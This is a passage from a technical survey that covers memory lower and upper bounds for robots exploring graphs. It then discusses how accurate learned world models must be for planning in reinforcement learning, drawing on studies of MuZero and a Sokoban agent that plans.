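Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues (2004), in *Graph Exploration By A Finite Automaton*, use a model in which junctions have no names. At a junction where *d* streets meet, the exits are numbered 1 to *d* in any order, so one street may be exit 2 at one end and exit 5 at the other. When the robot arrives, it sees how many exits there are and which one it came in by. This information and the robot's current state determine its next state, which determines the exit it takes. A robot with *K* states has log₂ *K* bits of memory. The figures in this section count only this memory, not the length of the rule the robot follows.

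The robot needs the exit numbers. Suppose three dead-end streets meet at a junction and the robot cannot tell them apart. As Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc (2007) point out in *Impact of memory size on graph exploration capability*, after the robot has visited two of them, it cannot distinguish the one it visited first from the one it has never entered.

### Every robot has a trap

Take a robot with three states that uses exits 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and put it at junction A of this network.

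| Junction | Exit 1 leads to | Exit 2 leads to | Exit 3 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | D | C |
| B | A | C | D |
| C | D | B | A |
| D | C | A | B |

The robot drives from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, where it starts again with exit 1. It never reaches D, although D is next to all three junctions on its route.

Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that every robot with *K* states has a trap of this kind with at most *K* + 1 junctions. Their robot must drive along every street, and in the trap it misses at least one. *The Space Complexity of Undirected Graph Exploration* (Disser and Klimm, 2022) explains that even if the robot only has to visit every junction, there is a trap whose size is at most a fixed multiple of *K*.

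The proof uses networks where every junction has three exits and every street has the same number at both ends. The robot learns nothing by arriving at a junction, because it always sees three exits and always enters by the number it just left by. Its whole sequence of moves is therefore fixed in advance. It has only *K* states, so within *K* moves it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same block of moves.

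On an endless branching network without loops, the robot drives to and fro in a small area if the block of moves cancels itself out, like 1, 2, 2, 1. If the block takes the robot somewhere new each time, the designer of the trap joins the place where the block ends to the place where it began, making a ring that the robot drives round for ever. In both cases the robot stays within a small part of the network, and the designer can attach something outside that part.

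A robot that can explore every network of up to *n* junctions therefore needs at least *n* states, or log₂ *n* bits of memory. For a million junctions, that is 20 bits.

### Searching by depth

*Depth-first search* is one method that works. The robot follows a route up to a fixed number of streets from its start, backs up one street, tries the next exit there, and repeats this until it has tried every route of that length. Then it raises the limit. It doesn't detect when two routes lead to the same junction, so it may search the same area many times.

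The robot only has to store the exits that lead back to its start, one for each street on its current route. It doesn't need to store which exit to try next, because when it backs up, it returns to a junction through the exit it tried last. Each stored exit takes log₂ *d* bits. The list takes about *D* log₂ *d* bits, where the *diameter* *D* is the number of streets between the two junctions farthest apart.

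No method that explores all networks of a given diameter *D* and degree *d* (the largest number of exits at any junction) can use much less memory than depth-first search. Fraigniaud and colleagues show that every robot with *K* states has a trap with a diameter of at most 4 log *K* + 2, with the logarithm in base *d* − 1. To explore every network with up to four exits per junction and a diameter of up to 22, a robot therefore needs more than 3⁵ = 243 states, or about 8 bits, while the list for depth-first search takes about 44. Both figures grow in proportion to *D* log *d*, so computer scientists say that the memory required is of *order* *D* log *d*.

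This result is good for compact networks but poor for spread-out ones. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 junctions has a diameter of 1,998, so the list may take 3,996 bits, about 200 times the lower limit of 20.

### Exploring with about as much memory as one address

Another simple method is to try every list of one exit, then every list of two exits, and so on, driving back to the start after each. In a long chain of *n* junctions, the lists must grow to about *n* exits, so storing one takes order *n* bits. In networks called expanders, every group of up to half the junctions borders on many others, so any junction is within order log *n* streets of any other. Lists of that length are enough, and if each junction has a fixed number of exits, storing one takes order log *n* bits.

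Reingold (2008), in *Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space*, found a way to treat any connected two-way network as if it were an expander. The method alternates two changes. One adds a direct link for every route of a fixed length, such as eight streets, which brings distant junctions closer together but gives each junction many more exits. The other replaces each junction with a small cluster of junctions that share its exits, which reduces the number of exits per junction and undoes only a little of the improvement. After order log *n* rounds, the network is an expander.

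The robot moves through the final network without building it. Each move there consists of a few moves in the previous round's network, each of those consists of a few moves in the round before that, and so on down to the real streets. The robot needs a fixed number of bits per round to track its place in a cluster, so order log *n* rounds take order log *n* bits. Reingold, in *On expander graphs and connectivity in small space*, compares this to the memory needed to store the name of a single junction.

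The method also produces a fixed list of instructions that works in every network of up to *n* junctions, wherever the robot starts. Each instruction has the form "leave by the second exit after the one you came in by". The robot can work out each instruction when it needs it, so it doesn't have to store the list.

For a million junctions, log₂ *n* is about 20, but the constant that multiplies it is large. Disser and Klimm's version of the method takes at least 80 rounds, and in each round the robot must record a position in a cluster of at least 2¹⁶ junctions. The total is more than 1,200 bits, and probably several times that. The table compares this with other methods for a million junctions with four exits each.

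| What the robot stores | Bits |
|---|---|
| Least possible memory for visiting everything without coin tosses | 20 |
| Counter for a long random drive | about 104 |
| Reingold's method | more than 1,200 |
| Map, if the network is a square grid with some streets closed | 1,998,000 |
| Plain list of connections, four per junction | 80,000,000 |

In the last row, each neighbour's name takes 20 bits. Listing each street only once would halve the total, but any encoding would need at least about 18 million bits for some networks of this kind, because there are roughly 2 to the power of 18 million such networks.

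An explorer doesn't need this much memory because it doesn't have to tell the networks apart. An agent needs log₂ *N* bits when each of *N* environments requires different behaviour, but here a single list of instructions succeeds in all of them. The model an agent needs to visit everything is tiny even when the environment takes millions of bits to describe.

### Coins instead of memory

The traps only catch robots whose moves are fixed in advance. A robot that chooses every exit at random eventually visits every junction, and it needs no memory if it never has to stop. According to Disser and Klimm, it has very probably visited every junction after *n*⁵ log *n* moves. A robot that does have to stop can count that many moves, which takes the 104 bits in the table.

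Reingold's method showed that a program can explore two-way networks with order log *n* bits of memory without tossing coins. It remained open until October 2026 whether coins are also unnecessary for every yes-or-no question that a coin-tossing program can settle with so little memory. OpenAI then published a proof that they are, in one of the 722 manuscripts that Fortnow describes in *Open No More* (2026). Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since released a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

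### The price in travel

If the junctions have names, depth-first search can record which ones it has visited and search beyond each only once. It then travels each of the 2 million streets at most twice, or 4 million moves in all, but the record alone takes a million bits, one per junction. The random explorer stores almost nothing, but it may need around 2 × 10¹² moves, the number of junctions times the number of streets.

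Reingold's method is far slower in practice. In Disser and Klimm's version, every junction of the final network has at least 65,536 exits, and the robot tries every list of exits up to a certain length. There are about 10⁹⁶ lists of just 20 exits. The travel time is still *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, but the power is too high for anyone to explore a city this way. The method proves that very little memory is enough, but it is little help in designing an actual robot.

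This is awkward for the proposal to measure difficulty by the size of the required model. A coin-tossing robot can explore a million identical junctions with a counter of about 100 bits, while navigating the 100 × 100 town by shortest routes requires a map of 19,800 bits. By that measure, exploring the junctions is the easier task. But as with Go, the size of the model leaves out much of the work. The exploration takes 2 × 10¹² moves, which most people would hesitate to call easy.

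Visiting every junction is also a much weaker requirement than reaching any given junction quickly. The explorer will pass the station, but it doesn't know when, and it may not be able to find a short route back. If the closures follow no pattern, a taxi driver who must take the shortest route at once needs nearly the whole map, which is 1,998,000 bits for a grid of a million junctions. A driver who could explore the whole town again before each trip would need much less memory.

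### One-way streets

A robot can undo a move on a two-way street but not on a one-way street. Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018) report in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* that one-way streets raise the memory required to at least order *n* log *d*, which is more than order *n* and so comparable to a map.

A network that works like a combination lock shows where the number comes from. It is a chain of *n* junctions with *d* exits each. At every junction but the last, one exit leads to the next junction and the rest lead back to the start. Every exit from the last junction leads back to the start. The robot sees the same thing everywhere and cannot tell how it arrived. To reach the last junction, it has to take *n* − 1 correct exits in a row.

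The robot must be able to open every such lock, so its sequence of moves must contain every possible combination of *n* − 1 exits. It receives no new information, so its present state determines everything it will do next, and each state can begin only one combination. There are *d* to the power *n* − 1 combinations, so the robot needs at least that many states, or (*n* − 1) log₂ *d* bits of memory. That is 18 bits for ten junctions with four exits each, and about 2 million bits for a million such junctions.

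Choosing exits at random helps little here. In the lock with ten junctions, a robot that does this gets all nine exits right once in 262,144 attempts, and each further junction makes success four times rarer. Listing the network's connections takes about the same number of bits whether the streets are one-way or two-way, but on one-way streets the robot can no longer explore by trying an exit and going back.

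### Leaving the memory on the ground

A robot driving round a ring of identical junctions visits all of them but cannot detect when it has finished. If it drops a pebble at the start, it can stop when it finds the pebble again. Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues (2005), in *Space Lower Bounds for Graph Exploration via Reduced Automata*, show that even with one pebble, a robot needs on the order of log *n* bits of memory to explore every network of up to *n* junctions and stop.

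Stopping can take more memory than exploring. In a network without loops, a robot with fixed memory can visit everything by always leaving by the next exit after the one it came in by. According to Disser and colleagues, it needs at least order log log log *n* bits to stop when it has finished, and order log *n* to stop where it started.

A little outside help is much more useful in flat mazes. A maze here is any connected part of a square grid, like the grid town, and the robot has a compass. Lothar Budach proved in the 1970s that no robot with a fixed memory, however large, can explore all such mazes unaided. Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed in 1978 that a single robot with fixed memory can explore all of them, whatever their size, if it has two pebbles. Frank Hoffmann later showed that one pebble is not enough.

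The information is now stored outside the robot, in the positions of the pebbles. In a maze of a million junctions, a pebble can lie in any of a million places, so it can record about 20 bits. Two pebbles can record about 40, and more in a larger maze. The compass also matters, because it gives the exits consistent names throughout the maze. Blum and Kozen found that without a compass, even three cooperating robots with fixed memory cannot explore every network that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines.

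For two-way networks in general, Disser and colleagues prove that a robot with fixed memory needs order log log *n* pebbles, and that this many are enough. For a million junctions, log₂ log₂ *n* is only 4.3, and squaring the number of junctions adds just 1 to it. (The number of pebbles is this figure times a constant.)

Their method uses the pebbles to build up memory in stages. With only a few bits, Reingold's method can't explore a large network, but it leads the robot along a route that it can repeat. The number of different junctions on this route grows exponentially with the number of bits. The robot places a few pebbles along the route, and their positions serve as additional memory. With this larger memory, the robot can follow a longer route, where a few more pebbles add more memory still.

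Suppose every stage doubles the robot's memory. Starting from 1 bit, the robot has 32 bits after five stages. Reaching order log *n* bits therefore takes order log log *n* stages, each with a fixed number of pebbles. If a route contains fewer new junctions than it should, the robot has explored the whole network. It can then stop and return to its start, even if nobody told it how many junctions there were.

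Giving the robot more memory doesn't gradually reduce the number of pebbles it needs. Disser and colleagues show that a robot with (log *n*)^0.99 bits still needs order log log *n* pebbles, while one with a large enough multiple of log *n* bits needs none. Replacing the pebbles with robots that can move and remember things themselves still leaves the number needed at order log log *n*.

Someone who prepares the network in advance can help the robot even more. Fraigniaud and colleagues note in their 2007 paper that if that person chooses the exit numbers well, a robot with a single state visits every junction by always taking the next exit after the one it came in by. It then travels along every street once in each direction. Cohen, Fraigniaud and colleagues study the effect of putting short labels on the junctions beforehand in *Label-Guided Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton*. Like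 the signposts in the grid town, these aids shrink the required model without making the network smaller.

### The smallest robot brain

The results so far concern one task, and each memory-saving method took much ingenuity to find. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) ask how small a robot's memory can be for any given task. They call the robot's internal states and the rule that updates them an *information transition system*. In *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022) describe such a system as minimal and sufficient if it can do the task but could not if anything were removed.

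The approach starts from a robot that remembers everything it has done and observed, then merges histories that the robot does not need to tell apart. Two merged histories must stay merged whenever the same action and observation follow both, so that the robot can still keep its memory up to date.

One of their examples is a ring-shaped space around an obstacle. Gates divide the ring into regions, each with one red gate and one green gate. An observer sees only the colour of each gate as the robot passes through it, and must say whether the robot has always gone round in the same direction. A robot that enters a region by the red gate and keeps going leaves by the green one, so two gates of the same colour in a row mean that it has turned back.

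The observer needs to remember both whether the robot has turned back so far and the colour of the last gate, which makes four states. The colour is needed because the robot hasn't turned back after either "red, green" or "red, green, red". If the next gate is green, it has turned back in the first case but not in the second.

| What the observer remembers | After a red gate | After a green gate |
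|---|---|---|
| No gate yet | last gate red | last gate green |
| Last gate red | turned back | last gate green |
| Last gate green | last gate red | turned back |
| Turned back | turned back | turned back |

None of these four can be merged, so the observer needs 2 bits of memory. This holds however many regions the ring has, because the observer never needs to know which region the robot is in.

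Now suppose the robot itself has to keep going in one direction. It can move in a way that lets it through only green gates or only red gates. After a red gate it chooses the motion for green gates, and after a green gate it chooses the motion for red ones. Three states are enough because the robot never turns back, so it doesn't need a state to record that it has. In this example, acting well takes less memory than judging whether someone else has acted well.

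Sakcak and colleagues prove that minimal systems exist in general, and that under broad conditions there is only one for a given observation task. For tasks that involve acting, they define the minimum for a given plan, as the least memory with which a robot can behave in exactly that way. Another plan might do the same job with less memory. For example, merging the states of a robot that uses depth-first search never turns it into one that uses Reingold's method, because the two follow different routes. Finding the model a task requires would mean comparing the minimal systems of all the plans that succeed, and the theory does not provide a general way to do that.

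### Ordinary surroundings

A trap is built for one particular robot. A two-state robot can visit all four junctions of the network that keeps the three-state robot away from junction D, however the exits are numbered, if its choice of exit may depend on how it came in as well as on its state. The lower limit of log₂ *n* bits means that no robot with less memory succeeds in every network of *n* junctions. A particular network, such as the streets of a real town, may require less.

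Identical junctions are also rare outside mathematics. The 2007 paper by Fraigniaud and colleagues shows that if every junction has the same number of exits, and the exits may be numbered in the least helpful way, a robot with one state can explore only rings and networks of one or two junctions. It also shows that adding a few junctions with many exits to any network lets a one-state robot explore all of it, using those junctions as flags. Real towns are full of such cues, including shop fronts, slopes and the position of the sun. Some insects find their way over long distances with very little memory, probably in part because they can use such cues.

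The upper limits carry over to ordinary places better than the lower ones. A method that works in every two-way network also works in the easy ones, so order log *n* bits are enough for a town of *n* junctions, whatever its layout. But these proofs assume that the robot never miscounts an exit and that no street closes while it explores. A robot using depth-first search that misreads one exit can no longer rely on its list to get back to its start. The random explorer is slower, but it keeps no list, so it can continue from wherever it is after a mistake.

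## Experiments with programs that plan from a learned model

A program that learns its model from experience usually gets some of it slightly wrong. For example, after ten trips with the drawbridge down, it may record the chance of getting across as 1 instead of 0.9. Planning can magnify such mistakes, because each prediction starts from the state predicted before it. A model therefore needs to be more or less accurate depending on how far ahead the program plans, and more or less complete depending on what it plans for. In this section, model size means the number of independent quantities in a model, unless a figure is given in bits.

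### How one-step errors add up

Most planning programs discount future rewards. With a *discount factor* γ, a reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one. A reward therefore shrinks to about a third after 10 steps if γ is 0.9, or after about 100 steps if γ is 0.99. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from it. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

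The *simulation lemma* limits how wrong these values can be when a program calculates them in an inaccurate model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its original form as

|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Here *V* is the true value of following some policy, *V̂* is its value in the model, ε_R is the largest error in the reward, and ε_T is the largest error in the transition probabilities, where the error is summed over all the next states. A model that moves 1 per cent of the probability from the right states to wrong ones has an ε_T of 0.02, because that 1 per cent is counted once where it is missing and again where it is surplus.

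The square comes from multiplying two effects. A wrong next state can cost up to the whole value of the future, 1/(1 − γ), and the model can make the same error again at each of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. But this counts some of the error more than once, since a prediction that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong again. Lobel and Parr instead follow the share of the probability that is still in the right place, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^*t* after *t* steps. This gives

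|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

and they prove that no lower limit holds in general. The table compares the two for a model that has the rewards exactly right.

| Probability misplaced at each step | γ = 0.9, original limit | γ = 0.9, tight limit | γ = 0.99, original limit | γ = 0.99, tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 99 | 49.7 |
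| 5% | 4.5 | 3.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

For example, an error can reach the tight limit when a taxi never breaks down and earns 1 unit per step, but the model assigns it a 1 per cent chance of breaking down for good at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the taxi's future earnings are worth 100 units, but 50.3 in the model.

A program that chooses its policy in the wrong model can lose up to twice these amounts. With 1 per cent of the probability misplaced, it loses at most 1.7 units out of 10 if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.99, it could lose 99.5 out of 100, so the guarantee is almost worthless. To keep the error in the values below a tenth of the maximum, a model can misplace 1.2 per cent of the probability if γ is 0.9 but only 0.11 per cent if γ is 0.99, which requires three or four more binary digits for each stored probability. This agrees with the proof that agents with longer goals need more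 accurate models. These are worst cases, however, and an error about a street that nobody uses does no harm.

In theory, the loss from planning with a learned model, as a share of the maximum value, grows only in proportion to the horizon. Yet engineers often find that errors compound worse in learned models than in model-free methods. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that practical models do not minimise the error used in the theory. Many predict a single next state and are trained to reduce its distance from the one that actually occurred. If a drawbridge is down nine times in ten, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a bridge nine-tenths of the way down, which may never occur.

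Erik Talvitie reported in 2017 that models trained on screen images easily generate pictures the real game could never show, and that errors then often accumulate. According to Jiang, a small distance between the predicted state and the real one is good enough if similar states have similar values, as in many problems of steering and balancing. This condition fails for a driver at a drawbridge, because a bridge that is nearly lowered is worth much less to the driver than one that is fully lowered.

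### Shorter plans for poorer models

A program with a poor model can often do better by planning less far ahead than its task requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. The program estimated its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 random ten-step trips, then planned in that model with a discount factor from 0 to 0.99. The researchers measured how much reward its policy lost in the true environment, where the discount factor was always 0.99.

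The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, on average and in nearly every problem. But even with 50 trips it averaged no more than about 0.65, which corresponds to planning three steps ahead in a task with a horizon of 100 steps.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, the error of fitting accidents in the data. If the program plans with a discount factor of 0, it takes whichever action brings the highest immediate reward, so the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be best. With ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 policies. Picking one then takes at least 8 bits, compared with none at a discount factor of 0. A few short trips may not contain enough information to pick well from so many.

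They also prove a limit on the loss that has two parts. If *g* is the discount factor for planning and γ the one that defines the task, the first part is

(γ − *g*)/((1 − γ)(1 − *g*)) × the maximum reward per step.

This is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it falls to 0 as *g* approaches γ. The second part is the loss from errors in the model. It rises with *g*, because a longer horizon admits more policies, and falls with the square root of the amount of data. The total is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate *g*. The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. For *g* = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the first part alone is 90 units, but the program never lost more than about 5 in the paper's detailed example.

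The same thing happens when the model is accurate but there is too little time to search it. In a second test, the program had a correct simulator of a robot collecting rock samples, and simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trips before each move. In each case a medium planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trips. A limited sample of a perfect model is an imperfect model, so extra computing time can have the same effect as extra data.

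No single discount factor was best for every amount of data. A program can choose one by setting aside part of its data and checking which value does best on it. Jiang and colleagues found that this came close to the best fixed choice each time. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) lets a program plan further ahead in states where its model is reliable.

Planning with a learned model of a simulated machine still works best at a limited horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon on four control tasks while keeping the trained model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, only balancing a pole on a cart went better than at the usual 6. On the other three tasks, the reward fell by 9 to 86 per cent, although planning took more than three times as long. The planner replans from a real observation after every step, so it never depends on an accurate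 prediction 20 steps ahead.

A short plan can miss rewards that come after its last step. In Go, for example, looking three moves ahead and counting the points so far is not enough to win. A program can account for later rewards by estimating the value of the last state each plan reaches. These estimates hold some of the program's knowledge, so its model needs to hold less.

### What a model may leave out

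Suppose each of the 16 junctions in the small town has a screen that switches between two adverts at random. A full description of the town now includes what each screen shows, so the number of states rises from 16 to 16 × 2¹⁶ = 1,048,576. But the adverts don't affect the streets or the reward, so a planner can merge all states in which the driver is at the same junction.

A planner can safely merge states if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each merged group. Such a grouping is called a *bisimulation*. Planning with the groups gives a policy that is optimal in the full environment. Merging states shrinks the model, much as merging histories gives a robot its smallest sufficient memory.

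Learning such a grouping is harder than using one. If a program can choose its own groups and is scored in training on how well it predicts the next group, it can improve its score by choosing groups that are easy to predict. For example, when the only reward is for reaching the station, the program could ignore whether the drawbridge is up. It would then have one fewer random event to predict, even though the driver needs to know. Jiang's 2024 note shows that a bad model of a predictable world can get the same score as a good model of an unpredictable one.

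Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow a model to leave out even more. Many planning methods use the model for only one calculation, which they repeat many times:

new value of *s* = average of [reward + γ × old value of the next state].

Two models are *value equivalent* for given sets of policies and value functions if this calculation always gives the same result in both. Their predictions of what happens next may still be completely different.

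For example, suppose the far side of the drawbridge is worth 10 to a driver and the near side 0. With a 90 per cent chance of getting across, the next state is worth 9 on average. A false model in which the driver always ends up at a third junction worth 9 gives the planner the same value. If the passenger then asks for an address on the near side, the two sides swap values and the true average becomes 1. The false model now gives the wrong value, unless the third junction is worth exactly 1 for the new trip.

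Each additional value function therefore rules out more false models. The environment described earlier has 20 states, 5 actions and 1,900 independent transition probabilities. If a model has to give the right answers for all policies and ten independent value functions, at most 1,000 of those probabilities remain free. With 20 independent functions, none remain free, so only the true model is left.

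Grimm and colleagues tested whether a model can be smaller if it only has to get the value calculation right. They restricted the models' capacity by forcing every prediction through a small number of intermediate quantities. They trained some models to predict the next state as well as possible and others only for the value calculation. The tasks were moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. Planning with the models trained for the value calculation earned more reward, and the advantage was greatest when the models were smallest.

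In some of these tests, the researchers supplied true value functions, which a learner would not normally have. But the advantage remained when they used functions drawn from those the agent could represent. This is good evidence that the required model can be much smaller than an accurate description of the environment. A small model built to describe everything uses part of its capacity on details that planning does not need.

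### What MuZero learned

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is the best-known example of a program whose model need not describe its environment. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched using the exact rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero had to learn what its moves would lead to, yet it matched AlphaZero in all three games and outperformed earlier programs on Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits MuZero with showing that a useful model need not predict what the screen will look like.

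One part of MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part takes a list and a move and produces the next list and a predicted reward. A third part uses a list to estimate the position's value and which moves are promising (the *policy prior*). Training runs the model a few steps forward along moves from a real game and corrects its predictions of reward, value and choice of move, but it doesn't require the lists to match the board.

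To choose a move, MuZero runs a series of simulations in this model. Each one follows a line of imagined moves, favouring moves that have scored well, have seldom been tried or have a high prior probability. When a simulation reaches an untried move, MuZero adds the predicted position to its search tree, estimates its value and updates the averages along the line. The program tends to play the move it explored most often.

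*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training as learning a value-equivalent model. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero learns such a model. They trained 80 agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the model's predicted rewards with the true ones.

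For the agent's own policy, the model's predictions were nearly perfect one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew steadily up to the limit of five or ten steps. For other policies, the errors were larger the less likely the agent was to choose the actions involved. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

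To test the model alone, He and colleagues removed the policy prior and the value estimates from the search. The program then had to try all actions evenly and judge them by running the model forward. This worked somewhat with the pole, but failed completely with the spacecraft and in Breakout. The same search did much better when it used the true rules instead of the learned model. The prior had kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was accurate.

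The likely cause is that the model learned from games in which the agent mostly chose actions it already preferred. The training target adds to the problem, as Jiang shows with two small examples. In the first, a road has 30 junctions and only the last turn affects the reward. A false model is correct except that it predicts a huge reward for turning right 30 times in a row. A driver who turns at random does this about once in a billion trips, so training on rewards alone would almost never expose the mistake. If the false model also had to predict each next state, it would be wrong after the first right turn.

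The second example is a random environment in which the true model scores worse than a false one. Suppose that exactly one of two bridges is open each morning, each equally often, and that drivers can see which one when they reach the river, so a driver who looks always gets across. The training data, however, come from drivers who picked a bridge at random. For each recorded choice, the true model randomly samples which bridge is open, independently of which one was open that morning. Its prediction of success (1) or failure (0) is therefore wrong half the time, and its average squared error is 1/2. A false model that always predicts 1/2 has an error of only 1/4. Training therefore favours the false model, which undervalues the trip by half.

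MuZero's designers built it for environments without this kind of randomness, and its results show how little a model has to contain in them. But a model that suffices for one skilled way of playing may be useless for judging another. The model a program needs depends on the policies it has to compare as well as on its goal.

### How much the search contributes

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines where planning helps MuZero, using eight tasks that include Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. MuZero plans by searching, which it can do to work out what its policy should learn, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions in the final test. The table gives the median score when MuZero used search for only some of these purposes, on a scale where 0 is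 an untrained program and 100 is the full MuZero.

| Where the program uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks only one step ahead, while learning) | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To work out what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these and in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. By the time of the test, the program's policy already includes much of what the search found. Searching during the test was important only in Go and in Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-part pendulum.

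Deep search was not necessary for learning either. With a tree only two steps deep, the program learned reasonably good policies, even in Sokoban and Go. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, far more than most had used in training, the median score fell by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the model accumulated.

Replacing the learned model with the true simulator improved the median score by only about 2 points, so the model was often not the main weakness. A search that tried every action in turn performed very badly even with the simulator, because the value estimates were unreliable for states that the agent would not normally enter. As in the experiments of He and colleagues, the program had to stay close to states it had learned about.

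A more complete model did not help much. Hamrick and colleagues also trained versions that had to reconstruct what the agent saw. These versions had slightly more accurate models, but the pattern of results stayed the same. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) varied the weight that training gave to reconstructing the board or screen and found no clear trend in playing strength in Go and Breakout.

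Hamrick and colleagues accept that the tasks demanded too little planning, since the agent was tested in the kind of situation it had practised, where a good habit is enough. They conclude that many popular benchmarks may not test sophisticated reasoning. They also tried a simplified Pac-Man game in mazes that the agent had never seen. Searching with the true simulator helped, especially after training on few mazes, but the agent still performed far worse than one trained directly on the new mazes, because an accurate simulator could not make up for poor estimates of which positions were good.

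### Planning without a built-in model

An agent trained by ordinary trial and error might learn to search by itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this in an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that learned from reward over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no model or search procedure, yet agents of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero.

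The researchers looked for two facts about each square of the board: the side from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Small probes could predict both far better from the network's activity than from the board itself. With 64 squares and five possible answers for each fact, a plan made up of these facts takes at most 64 × 2 × log₂ 5, or about 297 bits.

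The network builds its plans in stages, extending several routes at a time forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes dropping a route that turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, its plans became more accurate as it waited. Over the first 50 million steps of training, extra thinking time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the point when the probes could decode its plans well.

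A probe might still pick up information that the network does not use. To test this, the researchers changed the plan directly. In 200 specially designed puzzles, they added activity to the network that encoded taking the longer of two routes and not taking the shorter. Changes to the third layer made the agent walk the longer route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar strength. For box routes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. The result was weakest for box routes when the first layer was changed, at 56.2 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent.

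This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's actions. So an agent without a separate, designed model can still contain a world model and plan with it, at least in Sokoban. Sokoban is a favourable case because it has few rules and no randomness, and what happens on a square depends only on its neighbours. The network also has a grid of cells that matches the board. Most of the difficulty is in the search, as in Go. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

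### From games to robots

Games allow experiments that are impossible on a real street. Researchers have a game's exact rules, so they can substitute them for the learned model and see which failures disappear. They can also repeat a situation exactly with one action changed. These experiments can show that a limited model is enough for a particular game, or that a particular model is too poor to support a search.

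The game experiments provide much less evidence about the model that a robot or a driver needs. Most of the games show the player everything that matters and involve little chance. The program can practise for millions of steps, and somebody has already defined the reward. A real town has hidden conditions and changing errands, and each of these adds distinctions that a model may have to keep.

Robots use learned models to plan and to learn. In their survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trace these models from early programs that predicted camera images to later ones that, like MuZero, predict only a compact internal state. One of the later programs, DayDreamer, trained physical robots partly on imagined experience. Wang, Cheng and colleagues warn against judging such models by the realism of the videos they generate. A realistic video of a robot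 arm lifting a cup does not show that the model would predict a different outcome if the arm moved differently, or that its predictions improve the robot's behaviour.

A model that accurately predicts the effects of actions may still produce bad plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a world model on a simulated task called TwoRoom, using the same planner and the same starting situations. The version with the smallest one-step prediction error was the worst at reaching distant goals.

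A possible reason is that the planner scores a plan only by where it ends. A sharper model may lead it to choose nearly maximal movements, while a vaguer one leads to more moderate plans. With more steps, the planner using the accurate model stopped moving away from the goal but still did not reach it. The three versions also differed in how much of the recent past they took into account, so the comparison cannot show that accuracy itself caused the worse results. It also does not isolate the effect of model size, which would require training larger and smaller versions in the same way.

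## Experiments on model size and performance in new situations

To isolate the effect of size, researchers train models of different sizes on the same data and test them on data not used in training. They have often done this with neural networks that classify images or predict text, but less often with agents. Large networks do far better in these tests than one would expect from an old argument for small models. In that argument, a model's size is the number of bits needed to describe it, while people usually measure a network by its number of *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. These two measures can differ greatly.

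### The case for short rules

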